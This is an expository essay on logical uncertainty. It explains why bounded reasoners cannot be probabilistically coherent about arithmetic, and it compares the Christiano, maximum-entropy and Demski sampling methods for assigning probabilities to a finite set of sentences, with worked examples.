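# How a Bounded Reasoner Should Choose Which Sentences to Represent: Accuracy Against Computational Cost

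## Why a limited reasoner must choose which sentences to represent

Probability theory is the standard account of reasoning under uncertainty. A Bayesian reasoner gives each of many claims a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and revises them by Bayes' theorem as it makes observations. Textbooks usually attach probabilities to events, such as a coin landing heads. Logicians and philosophers often attach them to sentences instead, because a sentence can state almost anything a reasoner might want an opinion about, such as that rain will fall in Lisbon tomorrow, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, or that a certain computer program will stop. Such an assignment is a function P that maps each sentence A of a language to a number P(A).

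Any language of interest has infinitely many sentences. A bounded reasoner, an agent with limited time and memory that cannot work out every consequence of its beliefs, can store probabilities for only some of them. The larger problem is that the usual rules of probability constrain the probabilities of related sentences so strictly that no program can follow the rules over a language that includes arithmetic, however much memory it has.

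### Coherence

An assignment is coherent if it agrees fully with logic and with the probability axioms. The logician Haim Gaifman formalised the idea in 1964. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define it relative to a fixed set of axioms, such as those of arithmetic, and two of their rules do most of the work:

- If the axioms prove A, then P(A) = 1.
- If the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

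More familiar constraints follow from these. "A or not A" is provable and its two halves exclude each other, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. A conclusion must also be at least as probable as any premise that provably implies it. If A provably implies B, then A and "not B" exclude each other, so P(A) + P(not B) is at most 1. Substituting 1 − P(B) for P(not B) gives P(A) ≤ P(B).

Coherence is demanding because it depends on what is provable, however long the proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is provable in arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent reasoner must give both statements probability 1. If the claim is false, the reasoner must give it probability 0.

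Most people would answer differently, at least for a digit far enough out. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, assigns a probability of about one-tenth to each possible value of the digit of π in place 10^100, although nothing about π is random and nobody has proved that its digits occur equally often. One-tenth seems the sensible answer for someone who cannot run the calculation, but it violates coherence.

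The assumption at fault is logical omniscience, the idea that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Uncertainty about these consequences is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* distinguishes it from empirical uncertainty with the example of a computer running a known algorithm. Someone may be unsure of the output because an unseen coin toss determined the input, or because they know the input but haven't worked out what the algorithm does with it. Thinking longer can remove only the second kind of uncertainty, which is logical.

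Logical uncertainty also arises in empirical reasoning. Bayes' theorem uses the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis, and, as the Alignment Forum's entry *Logical Uncertainty* points out, finding that probability requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine an agent that knows the true physics and initial conditions of its universe but can work out the consequences only very roughly. The agent is very uncertain about what will happen, even though it has no empirical uncertainty about which universe it is in.

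### Why no program is coherent about arithmetic

A program could compute a distant digit of π, but it would take longer than anyone could wait. For the whole language of arithmetic, the problem goes beyond running time, because no program, however fast, can assign coherent probabilities to all the sentences.

Arithmetic can describe how any computer program runs. If a program f halts with output x, the record of its steps amounts to a proof of the sentence "f outputs x". A coherent reasoner therefore gives probability 1 to the correct output sentence for every program that halts. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues compare its knowledge to that of someone who has finished thinking forever.

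Now suppose that some program did compute a coherent P. One could then write a second program, d, that calculates P("d outputs 0") and outputs 1 if the result is above one half, and 0 otherwise. A standard theorem of computability theory guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way. Since P is computable, d halts.

- If d outputs 0, then "d outputs 0" is provable and P gives it 1. But with a number above one half, d would have output 1.
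- If d outputs 1, then "d outputs 0" is refutable and P gives it 0. But with a number that low, d would have output 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no coherent P is computable. Demski and Garrabrant reach the same conclusion from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that a sufficiently rich logical system leaves some sentences undecided and has no computable extension that decides them all. Any distribution must therefore be either uncomputable or inconsistent with logic somewhere.

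A natural repair is to require coherence only in the long run. The program keeps revising its estimate for each sentence, and the estimates converge on coherent values. Abram Demski proposed such a program in 2012. *Inductive Coherence* explains why this requirement is too weak. Convergence puts no constraint on the estimates at any particular time, so a program could assign 0.99 to a false sentence until it finds a refutation, then drop to 0, and still be coherent in the limit. This guarantee doesn't help someone who wants a probability for the result of a computation because the computation is too large to run, since the guarantee may take effect only after the computation has run.

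Starting from a computable distribution and updating on each theorem as it is proved doesn't help much either. According to Demski and Garrabrant, no such distribution contains a hypothesis that is right about all of mathematics, and the resulting beliefs can swing back and forth without settling.

### The two choices

A real reasoner must limit either the sentences it considers or how thoroughly it checks them for consistency. In the first case, it assigns probabilities only to a finite collection of sentences, called the sentence set S. A sentence outside S has no probability, which is different from having probability 0 or one half. In the second case, it settles for local consistency, checking only small groups of sentences or short proofs for conflict. The depth of checking is the size of those groups or the length of those proofs. The reasoner can also do both, and there are good reasons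 to think that it must.

Restricting the set of sentences is not enough, even when the set is tiny. Suppose it contains only the ten sentences "the digit of π in place 10^100 is 0" and so on up to 9. Full agreement with arithmetic still requires probability 1 for one of them and 0 for the other nine, and nobody knows which one is true. A check that considers only short proofs is more reasonable. A short proof shows that exactly one of the ten is true, so the probabilities must sum to 1, and assigning one-tenth to each passes the check.

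The problem is general. Nilsson's *Probabilistic Logic* (1986) presents a method for combining logic and probability that works in any system where we can determine whether a finite set of sentences is consistent. We can't always do that in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some" in which mathematicians usually write the axioms of arithmetic, so the method applies there only to the cases where we can.

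It is hard to weaken the demand while keeping every sentence. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) describe a case in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds to go, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within reach. Clearly he may look at the note, but standard decision theory cannot explain why. It represents him as already certain of every logical truth, including the solution, so he would gain nothing from the small effort of looking.

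Dropping coherence altogether would let Watson be unsure of the answer. It would also let him be more confident that the day is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, and that is a plain mistake. The sensible compromise would seem to be to respect the obvious implications and excuse failures over the rest. Elga and Rayo show that a single set of probabilities cannot do this. Take a chain of sentences A1, A2, ..., An in which each obviously implies the next. Respecting each step means

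P(A1) ≤ P(A2) ≤ ... ≤ P(An),

and so P(A1) ≤ P(An), whether or not anyone could see at a glance that A1 implies An. Since long proofs proceed by obvious steps, a reasoner that respects every obvious step ends up respecting the long proofs as well.

The argument assumes that every link in the chain has a probability. If S contains A1 and An but omits the sentences between them, no series of inequalities connects the two, and the reasoner can be more confident of A1 than of An without violating any step it represents. Omitting sentences weakens the logical constraints on those that remain. The reasoner therefore cannot choose S and the depth of checking independently, because what a given depth achieves depends on which sentences S contains.

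Another way to weaken the demand is to enforce P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. *Logical Induction* traces this idea to Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014. It leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof, and logical induction tries to fill that gap with a rule for revising them over time.

Christiano's report, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, dates from June 2014, when he was a Berkeley student and a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The report proposes a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updating them on observations. Its abstract, reprinted in MIRI's announcement, *New report*, identifies the main difficulty as relaxing logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner without losing useful inferences or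 the ability to learn correctly from evidence. The report also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so these observations can count as evidence about abstract mathematics.

### What the reasoner can leave out

A reasoner can leave most sentences out of S because they have no bearing on what it is trying to do. The online essay *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* illustrates this with a poker player and Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A player of Texas hold'em who has four hearts after the first three shared cards needs to know that 9 of the 47 unseen cards are hearts, which gives about a 19% chance of a flush on the next card. The theorem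 doesn't affect that figure, so the player can use probability theory without giving the theorem probability 1, or any probability at all.

The essay then claims that a Bayesian needs only "Boolean omniscience". Once the player has listed some basic sentences and distributed probability over every combination of true and false among them, "the next card is a heart or it is not" automatically gets probability 1, and the player needs no further knowledge of mathematics. This is right for cards, but one reply to the essay shows where it fails.

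Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that treats every possible program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. One such program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's theorem and, if it finds one, prints exactly the data the reasoner has observed. The reasoner has to know whether this program prints anything, which is the same as knowing whether Fermat's theorem is false. The essay's author called this example the most convincing he had met, though he went on to doubt whether knowing the answer amounts to giving the theorem a probability.

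Whether a reasoner can safely leave out a sentence therefore depends on what else is in S. If a player's sentences are all about cards, bets and opponents, none of them depends on Fermat's Last Theorem, so the player can leave it out. The player does need some logic and arithmetic, for example to know which hands beat which. The difficult cases are sentences whose relevance is not clear in advance.

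### Accuracy, cost and the word "complexity"

The reasoner must weigh the accuracy it gets from S against the computational cost. Accuracy here means how well its probabilities match the truth on the sentences that matter to it. Computational cost is the time and memory needed to compute and update its probabilities. Writers often call this cost "complexity", which makes it easy to confuse with two other things.

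The only reason to leave out of S a sentence that bears, even slightly, on something the reasoner cares about is that computation takes resources. If a reasoner could compute fully coherent probabilities over a large set, the same numbers would remain coherent over any smaller part of it, and the extra sentences would do no harm. This differs from the objection to complex models in statistics, which is that a model with many adjustable parts can overfit. A curve with ten free coefficients can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements and then predict the eleventh badly because it has fitted the noise along with the pattern, and a faster computer would not fix that.

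Description length, the number of symbols or bits needed to write a sentence down, is a poor guide to how much work it takes to evaluate the sentence. "The 10^100th digit of π is 7" fits on one line, but no existing computer could calculate whether it is true in any reasonable time. A sentence listing the temperature recorded in Lisbon at noon on each of a thousand days would run to several pages, but a clerk with the records could check it in an afternoon.

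## How probabilities are assigned once the set is chosen

Once the reasoner has chosen a finite set S, it needs a rule that assigns a probability to each sentence in S. Logic fixes some of these probabilities and limits others, but it leaves most of them open for the rule to set.

Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a short note from a MIRI workshop of December 2013, sets out what logic demands within a finite set. The note imagines a mathematician whose memory holds only the sentences in S. The set contains the negation of each of its members and one sentence that is trivially true. The mathematician's probabilities must then meet three conditions:

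- The trivially true sentence has probability 1.
- If S contains A, "A and B" and "A and not B", then P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).
- If A and B are logically equivalent, and S contains every sentence needed to write out the proof, then P(A) = P(B).

The third condition counts only proofs whose sentences are all in S, so the definition accounts for the effect of missing links in a chain of proof. Gaifman proposed something similar in 2004.

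Many assignments meet these conditions. For example, if S contains only A, "not A" and the trivial sentence, P(A) can be any number from 0 to 1. By 2014, researchers had proposed three ways to choose among these assignments.

### Christiano's method: staying close to starting weights

*Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* makes the choice by optimisation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Top down and bottom up logical probabilities*, describes a simplified version in four steps:

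1. Choose a finite set of sentences and include their negations.
2. Impose a weak consistency condition that a program can check between pairs of sentences in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. One such condition is that A and "not not A" have the same probability.
3. Give each sentence a starting weight, larger for shorter sentences. This length weighting is the "pre-prior".
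4. Of all the assignments that satisfy the condition, take the one closest to the starting weights, as measured by cross-entropy.

The cross-entropy of two distributions Q and P over the same outcomes, a quantity from information theory, is the sum of −Q(x) log P(x). It is the average surprise of someone who expects the outcomes with probabilities P when they occur with frequencies Q. For a fixed Q, it is smallest when P equals Q. Without constraints, a reasoner that fitted P to the weights by minimizing cross-entropy would therefore copy the weights, scaled to sum to 1, but the consistency condition forces P to differ from them.

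Each sentence starts with a weight, commonly 2 to the power of minus its length, so a sentence of 20 symbols gets a weight of about one in a million. These weights are not yet probabilities, because a sentence and its negation get similarly small weights but their probabilities must sum to 1. According to the post, a reasoner that knows nothing else gives each of them one half, however long they are. This works exactly only if a sentence and its negation have equal weight, so Hahn measures length in a way that makes them equal. Length starts to matter when several alternatives of different lengths compete.

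Checking probabilities only in pairs misses many inconsistencies. Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 1/2 to each of three mutually exclusive sentences, A, B and C. Every pair passes the check because its probabilities sum to 1, but all three sum to 3/2, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences cannot sum to more than 1.

There is a stronger check that a program can still run in polynomial time. Count a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0. The square of any number is at least zero, so the average value of (1 − A − B − C)² must be at least zero too. Multiplying out the square, and using the fact that A² = A when A is 0 or 1, gives the average as

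1 − P(A) − P(B) − P(C) + 2[P(A and B) + P(A and C) + P(B and C)].

With the probabilities above, this comes to 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, and the negative result shows the error. The full check requires every square of this kind to have a non-negative average, and a program can test them all at once by checking whether the table of pairwise probabilities is positive semidefinite. Christiano's report has a section on these methods. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) develops a related logic based on sums of squares, extended to statements about objects and the relations between them. Inference in this logic is tractable for expressions of bounded degree, which roughly means that only a limited number of sentences are multiplied together in any term.

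### Maximum entropy: assuming nothing beyond what has been proved

*Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* starts with a robot that has ten seconds to guess the last digit of the trillionth prime number. That is too little time to calculate the answer but enough to prove a few relevant facts. The paper proposes that the robot prove what it can and then choose the probabilities that add the least information to what it has proved.

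Entropy makes "least information" precise. A truth table for the n sentences in S has 2^n rows, one for each combination of true and false. The entropy of a distribution over the rows is the sum of −p log p, which is largest when every row has the same probability. Each theorem rules out the rows that contradict it, and the robot divides its probability equally among the rows that remain. P(A) is the share of those rows in which A is true. *Intelligence metrics with naturalized induction* gets the same number from fair coin tosses, one for each sentence, counting only the consistent results.

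Before it has proved anything, the robot gives every digit probability 1/2, since it hasn't yet noticed that the digits exclude one another. Its table has 1,024 rows. When it proves that at least one of the ten digits must be right, it strikes out the single row in which all ten sentences are false. The post works through a smaller case with three sentences, in which the robot gradually learns that exactly one of them is true:

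| Theorem proved | Rows left | P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1/2 |
| At least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 |
| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 |

If A is the true one, two of these theorems make the robot's answer worse. P(A) falls from 4/7 to 1/4 even though every step is a valid deduction. The last theorem doesn't mention A but still changes its probability, because it removes a row in which A was false. The robot therefore has to keep track of sentences linked to A through others, as well as theorems that mention A.

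Maximum entropy also makes P(A) depend on which other sentences are in S. On its own, A has probability 1/2. If S also contains a sentence D that provably implies A, three truth-table rows remain and A is true in two of them, so P(A) rises to 2/3. With three such sentences, otherwise unrelated, it rises to 8/9. If the added sentences are instead consequences of A, P(A) falls to 1/3 with one of them and to 1/9 with three. In each case, the reasoner has represented more sentences but observed nothing that bears on A.

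This is a serious defect in a method meant for a reasoner that chooses its own S. A commenter on *Intelligence metrics with naturalized induction* doubts that the probabilities ever settle as the set grows, because there may always be another sentence that shifts them substantially. Hahn reports that a workshop made stability an explicit requirement, meaning that as S expands towards the whole language, the probabilities should approach the same coherent limit whatever order the reasoner adds sentences in.

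### Demski's method: building theories at random

In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski assigns probabilities using a random theory, which is a set of sentences built by a random process. The process generates sentences one at a time, discards any that contradict those already in the theory, and adds the rest. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory.

This process gives coherent probabilities in its ideal form, which covers the whole language. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent theory, so the process eventually adds it, and its probability is 1. If A implies B, then B never contradicts a consistent theory that contains A, so any theory that contains A eventually contains B too, and P(A) ≤ P(B).

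No program can carry out the ideal process exactly. Demski's approximation searches for a contradiction for a limited time after each draw, and the limit increases with each new run. As the number of runs grows, the share that include sentence A approaches A's ideal probability.

*Top down and bottom up logical probabilities* adapts the idea to a finite set:

1. Start with the axioms.
2. Draw a sentence from S, with probability proportional to its starting weight.
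3. Check briefly whether it conflicts with the sentences already kept. If the check finds no conflict, keep it.
4. Go on until every sentence in S is either in or ruled out.
5. Repeat the whole process many times. P(A) is the share of runs that keep A.

Of the ten sentences about a distant digit of π, the method accepts the first one it draws, and short proofs then rule out the other nine. The ten are equally long, so each is drawn first in about a tenth of the runs. The method therefore gives each a probability of one-tenth without having that value built in.

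Demski points out that, because of the time limit, the approximation treats a sentence whose proof is too long to find exactly like a sentence with no proof, judging it by its fit with the evidence. This is useful because a general claim with such a proof can still gain probability as its instances turn out true, though Demski says that a precise version of this would need further assumptions. A later variant in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, developed by Benja Fallenstein, Demski and the post's author, samples Turing machines (idealised computer programs) instead of sentences.

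### One example under each method

Suppose the reasoner can prove that exactly one of the sentences A, B and C is true. Let their starting weights be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the weights of sentences of length 2, 3 and 3.

Maximum entropy ignores the weights and gives each sentence 1/3, as in the last row of the table above.

The probabilities assigned by sampling depend on the sentences' weights. If S contains only A, B and C, with weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the first sentence drawn excludes the other two. The weights sum to 1/2, so A is drawn first with probability (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, and B and C are each drawn first with probability 1/4.

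Adding the negations changes the result, even though they add no information about the world. If each negation has the same weight as its sentence and the six weights sum to 1, A comes first in a quarter of the runs. "Not B" or "not C" comes first in another quarter, and half of those runs end with A. So P(A) = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and B and C get 5/16 each.

These figures also depend on how good the consistency check is. Suppose it detects that no two of the three sentences can both be true but fails to detect that one of them must be. A run can then reject all three. Each time the process settles a new sentence, it is as likely to draw the negation as the sentence, so the chance of three rejections is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The three probabilities then sum to 7/8 instead of 1.

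For Christiano's method, the answer depends on the exact formula, and *Top down and bottom up logical probabilities* names cross-entropy without writing the formula out. The order of the two distributions matters. If the weights take the place of Q and the reasoner adjusts P, the minimum over the three sentences alone is at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the roles are reversed, all the probability goes to A, the shortest sentence. Including the negations would also change the calculation.

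Hahn writes out an earlier, cruder idea of Christiano's, which chooses the coherent P that maximises a weighted entropy. Each sentence contributes −w(A) P(A) log P(A), where w(A) is its starting weight. Hahn's note omits the minus sign, but without it the rule would favour extreme probabilities. Applied to the three sentences and their negations, the rule gives A a probability of about 0.40 and the other two sentences about 0.30 each.

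| Method | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sampling, three sentences only | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sampling, with negations | 3/8 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Christiano's 2013 weighted entropy, with negations | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

All four rows are coherent, so logic gives no reason to prefer one to another. The differences come from the starting weights and from what else is in S.

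### Updating on evidence

When a reasoner observes that E is true, Bayesian updating replaces P(A) with the conditional probability of A given E:

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

The updated probability of A after learning E is P(A and E) divided by P(E). Suppose A is "it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow", E is "the barometer is falling", and each has probability 1/2. These two numbers don't determine how probable rain should be once the reasoner sees the barometer falling. If rain and a falling barometer always go together, P(A and E) is 1/2 and the updated probability of rain is 1. If they never go together, both are 0. A reasoner that stores one number per sentence therefore needs "A and E" in the set S along with A and E.

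After a second observation, F, the reasoner has to divide P(A and E and F) by P(E and F), so the set has to include both of those conjunctions. A set of 100 sentences contains 4,950 pairs, which is a good reason to include only conjunctions that join a hypothesis to evidence the reasoner expects to meet.

The other two methods store this information differently. Each row of a truth table is a complete conjunction, so the reasoner updates on E by deleting the rows in which E is false, as it does when it proves a theorem. With sampling, the reasoner can discard the runs that rejected E and count how often A appears in the rest. This wastes a lot of work when E is improbable. If only one run in a million keeps E, the reasoner needs about a billion runs to be left with a thousand. Hahn says Demski's method is particularly weak at fast approximate updating, and the workshop's list of requirements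 includes a prior that the reasoner can quickly condition on any new axiom.

### Are longer sentences less likely?

Two of the methods favour short sentences. *Top down and bottom up logical probabilities* asks what information shows that longer sentences really are less likely, and reports "unresolved reservations" despite the practical advantages of favouring short ones.

Length is an unreliable guide to a sentence's probability. "A or B" is longer than A, yet it is at least as probable. Length also depends on notation, since a language with a single symbol for "prime" can state facts about primes more briefly than one that has to spell out the definition. Enforcing consistency fixes the first problem, because it requires P(A or B) ≥ P(A) whatever the starting weights, but it doesn't remove the dependence on notation.

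The reply is that length weighting makes inductive learning possible. Suppose a reasoner instead uses maximum entropy, which weights all rows of the table equally, and the law L implies twenty otherwise unrelated instances. L is true in only one row, where all twenty instances are true, and false in 2^20 rows. Its starting probability is therefore 1/(1 + 2^20), or about one in a million. After ten instances have turned out true, 1 + 2^10 = 1,025 rows remain, and L is still true in only one of them. The eleventh instance is true in 513 of the 1,025, so the reasoner gives it a probability of 0.5005, almost the same as before the ten successes.

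Now suppose L has a starting probability of 1/100, and its instances are like fair coin tosses if L is false. Ten successes are about a thousand times more likely if L is true. By Bayes' theorem, they raise the probability of L to about 0.91 and that of the eleventh instance to about 0.96. Hahn similarly asks that any sentence of length n that logic doesn't refute have a probability of at least 2^−n. Each success roughly doubles the odds on L in this example, so a law of length n would reach even odds after about n successes, however many further cases it covers.

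A commenter on *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* discusses this failure. They would have expected a robot that knows 3, 5 and 7 are prime to guess at least that all odd numbers are. That guess is wrong, since 9 is 3 × 3, but it is reasonable until the robot checks 9. The same commenter then defends the method on the grounds that a universal claim can be false in far more ways than it can be true, so maximum entropy should give it a low probability. This describes the method correctly but is a poor defence of it as a way of learning, because a reasoner that treats every pattern of results as equally likely has assumed in advance that past cases are no evidence about future ones.

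Maximum entropy also depends on starting weights. *davidad's shortform* argues that it is really a principle of minimum updating, which moves as little as possible from an implicit starting distribution. On this view, it makes sense only to the extent that this distribution makes sense as a prior. In the truth-table version, the starting distribution gives every row equal weight. If the assumption that longer sentences are less likely needs evidence, so does the assumption that all rows are equally likely.

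The case from learning, though, shows only that general claims need a starting probability that doesn't shrink with the number of their instances, which is a weaker requirement than length weighting. With infinitely many mutually exclusive hypotheses, the probabilities must fall off somehow, since at most ten can have probability 1/10 or more, and ordering the hypotheses by length is a convenient way to arrange this. But in a finite S, the reasoner could give a few general hypotheses equal starting probabilities and still learn well, so the case from learning doesn't require the longer of two rival laws to start with a lower probability.

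Length weighting also doesn't guarantee the confirmation of universal hypotheses, which *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) lists as a desirable property. Demski concedes that under his prior, the probability of a generalisation doesn't approach 1 as the reasoner sees more of its instances.

Christiano raised a different problem, which Hahn describes. Suppose a reasoner learns only that exactly 90% of a list of 10^100 unrelated sentences are true. It should then give each sentence a probability of about 0.9. Demski's process tends to reach the short sentences first, and it settles each by what amounts to a fair coin toss. After roughly 2 × 10^99 tosses, it has made 10^99 sentences false, which is the full 10%, and it has to make all the rest true. Sentences with short descriptions therefore end up with a probability near 0.5, even though they differ from the others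 only in length.

The same effect occurs with only three sentences, a, b and c. Let E be "exactly one of a, b and c is true", and suppose a and E are so much shorter than b and c that nearly every run decides a first, then E, then the other two. Half the runs accept a, and half of those also accept E, so P(a and E) = 1/4. Half the runs that reject a also accept E, so P(E) = 1/2. Given E, a therefore has probability 1/2, while b and c have 1/4 each. Maximum entropy gives each of them 1/3, which is the right answer for three sentences that differ only in length. It also gives 0.9 in the larger case.

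Length-weighted sampling can learn a law from its instances but misapplies a known frequency to individual cases, while maximum entropy applies the frequency correctly but fails to learn the law. The workshop considered having the reasoner learn a different statistic, that a sentence drawn at random *according to the starting weights* is true with probability 90%. The language would then have to be able to express statements about its own weights, which requires new symbols and a stronger definition of coherence. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* later separated the two skills. One paper deals with logical relations between claims, such as A implying B. The other deals with frequencies among similar claims, and gives a predictor the results of many small computations before it estimates the results of large ones. Part of that second problem is deciding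 which claims count as similar.

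## What a larger set makes possible

Adding sentences to S can let a bounded reasoner complete deductions that its checks would otherwise miss and learn from observations that would otherwise seem unrelated. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* lists these abilities separately in its wish-list: reasoning should reduce to ordinary deduction when all probabilities are 0 or 1, and it should allow induction from evidence.

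### Intermediate sentences

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy suggests doubling the side, which gives four times the area. Socrates draws this larger square as four copies of the original and adds a diagonal across each copy, so that the diagonals form a tilted square inside. The boy agrees that each diagonal cuts its copy in half, that the tilted square contains four of these halves, and that four halves make two squares, so he now knows that the tilted square has twice the original area.

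Socrates concludes that the boy knew it all along. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, finds this unsatisfying and asks how anyone learns from deduction if the conclusion is already implicit in the premises. A bounded reasoner can learn by representing sentences it had not represented before. The boy could check each step at a glance, but he had not represented the steps until Socrates asked his questions.

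The same thing happens with probabilities. Let A be a sentence the reasoner is certain of, and suppose C follows from A only through B. There is a short proof of B from A and another of C from B, but the two together are too long for the reasoner's checks. If S contains A and C but not B, no check connects them, and a reasoner with no other information leaves P(C) at 1/2. If it adds B, the short proofs give

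P(A) ≤ P(B) ≤ P(C),

and since P(A) = 1, P(C) must be 1 as well.

The link is useful even when A is uncertain. If P(A) is 0.9, P(C) must be at least 0.9. If C turns out to be false, P(A) must fall to 0, whereas a reasoner without B could go on believing A.

The intermediate sentence B helps because two short proofs are much easier to find than one long one. Suppose a proof can continue in ten ways at each step and C is six steps from A. A blind search may have to try a million (10^6) sequences of steps. If the reasoner knows to aim for B, halfway along, it needs to try at most a thousand sequences to get from A to B and another thousand to get from B to C. The saving depends on having the right B, since an irrelevant sentence would leave C at 1/2.

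A reasoner that follows Hahn's definition of coherence needs every sentence in the proofs to be in S, not only B. A reasoner with a separate program for checking short proofs can leave out the sentences within each one. Neither reasoner can settle a statement that the axioms leave undecided, however many intermediate sentences it adds.

The gain also depends on how the reasoner assigns its probabilities. With maximum entropy, adding B to the truth table leaves only one possible row, so C gets probability 1. If Demski's sampling checks only short proofs, it can accept "not C" before drawing B. It must then reject both B, which conflicts with "not C", and "not B", which conflicts with A. If all the sentences have equal weight, this happens in a third of the runs, so P(C) is only 2/3. Discarding those runs brings P(C) back to 1.

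A reasoner can sometimes do without B if it has met enough similar cases. MIRI describes a predictor that receives a series of sentences, each of which provably implies the next. Its probabilities eventually fit this pattern, even if it has not yet proved that the pattern holds. According to Yuan, logical induction has a related property: it eventually gives true statements high probability long before it receives their proofs. But these guarantees hold only eventually, over long series of sentences, so they offer little to a reasoner that needs an answer about a single C now.

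### Explanatory hypotheses

Suppose a reasoner is watching a run of trials, each of which can succeed or fail. A hypothesis H implies that every trial succeeds, and the reasoner gives it a starting probability of 0.1. If H is false, the trials are independent tosses of a fair coin. The probability of n successes in a row is then 1 if H is true and (1/2)^n if it is false, so by Bayes' theorem

P(H given n successes) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)^n).

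The next trial is certain to succeed if H is true and has a 50% chance of succeeding if H is false. Its probability of success is therefore P(H) + (1 − P(H))/2.

| Successes so far | P(H) | Next success, with H in S | Next success, without H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 (rounded) | 0.50 |

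A reasoner without H, or anything else linking the trials, still assigns 0.5 to the next success no matter how many it has seen. Better deduction wouldn't help, because five successes don't imply a sixth. Even with H in S, the logical constraints only require H to be no more probable than any of the successes it implies, so its probability could stay at 0.1. That probability rises because the reasoner conditions on the successes it observes.

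A reasoner could also link the trials without representing H. With H in S, the first two trials both succeed with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.325, and each succeeds with probability 0.55. If the reasoner stored these numbers instead of H, it would still give the next trial a probability of 0.325/0.55, or 0.59, after one success, as in the table. But it would need another conjunction for each further trial, and it would have no prediction for a trial it had not planned for. H covers any number of trials, including those the reasoner adds to S later.

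H is also fragile, because a single failure refutes it. The reasoner then goes back to 0.5, even if the previous 99 trials all succeeded. To learn from a pattern with exceptions, the reasoner needs a hypothesis that allows for them, such as that 90% of trials succeed.

### Mathematical theories as hidden structure

H can be a mathematical claim. Mathematicians weigh evidence for and against unproved conjectures. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) lists this, along with physical analogies and reasoning from randomness, among the non-deductive methods that help them discover proofs. MacFie (2017) gives an everyday example in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*. People who hear that an algorithm's running time grows in proportion to n log n usually assume it will be fast in practice. The constant factor could be absurdly large, but they have seen few algorithms where it is.

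In his 2014 report, Christiano also counts physical observations as evidence. The abstract in MIRI's announcement calls mathematical theories "latent structure constraining physical observations". Latent structure explains a pattern in what people observe but is not itself directly observed, as an infection explains a fever and a cough that arrive together.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, shows how this could work. Nobody can observe the conjecture itself. But if it is true and a certain computer works properly, the computer will find two primes that add up to 100 when told to search for them, and likewise for 102, 104 and so on. These are predictions about a physical machine, and each correct one can raise the conjecture's probability, as the successes did for H. If the conjecture is provable, only a reasoner without logical omniscience can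 learn about it this way, because a coherent reasoner already gives it probability 1.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret because the computer may have made an error. Suppose the reasoner assigns a probability of one in a million to the conjecture failing in the range the computer is searching, and one in a thousand to the computer wrongly reporting a failure. After a report of failure, a computer error is about a thousand times more likely than a real counterexample. If a second computer with independent errors and the same error rate also reports a failure, a real counterexample becomes about as likely as errors in both computers. The reasoner can compare these explanations only if S contains sentences about the computers as well as the conjecture.

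The more serious difficulty is knowing what to expect if the conjecture is false. Five successes were strong evidence in the H example because they would have been unlikely if H were false. But a false mathematical claim can hold for many more cases than that. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit from 2 onwards, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). This is true for every limit up to 906,150,256 and false for 906,150,257. A reasoner that used the numbers from the H example would have given the conjecture a probability above 0.99999 after twenty cases.

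Gottlob Frege objected that induction is poorly suited to arithmetic because numbers lack the uniformity that makes it reliable elsewhere. As MacFie puts the objection, statements about different numbers are distinguishable, so their truth values are not random samples from a single population.

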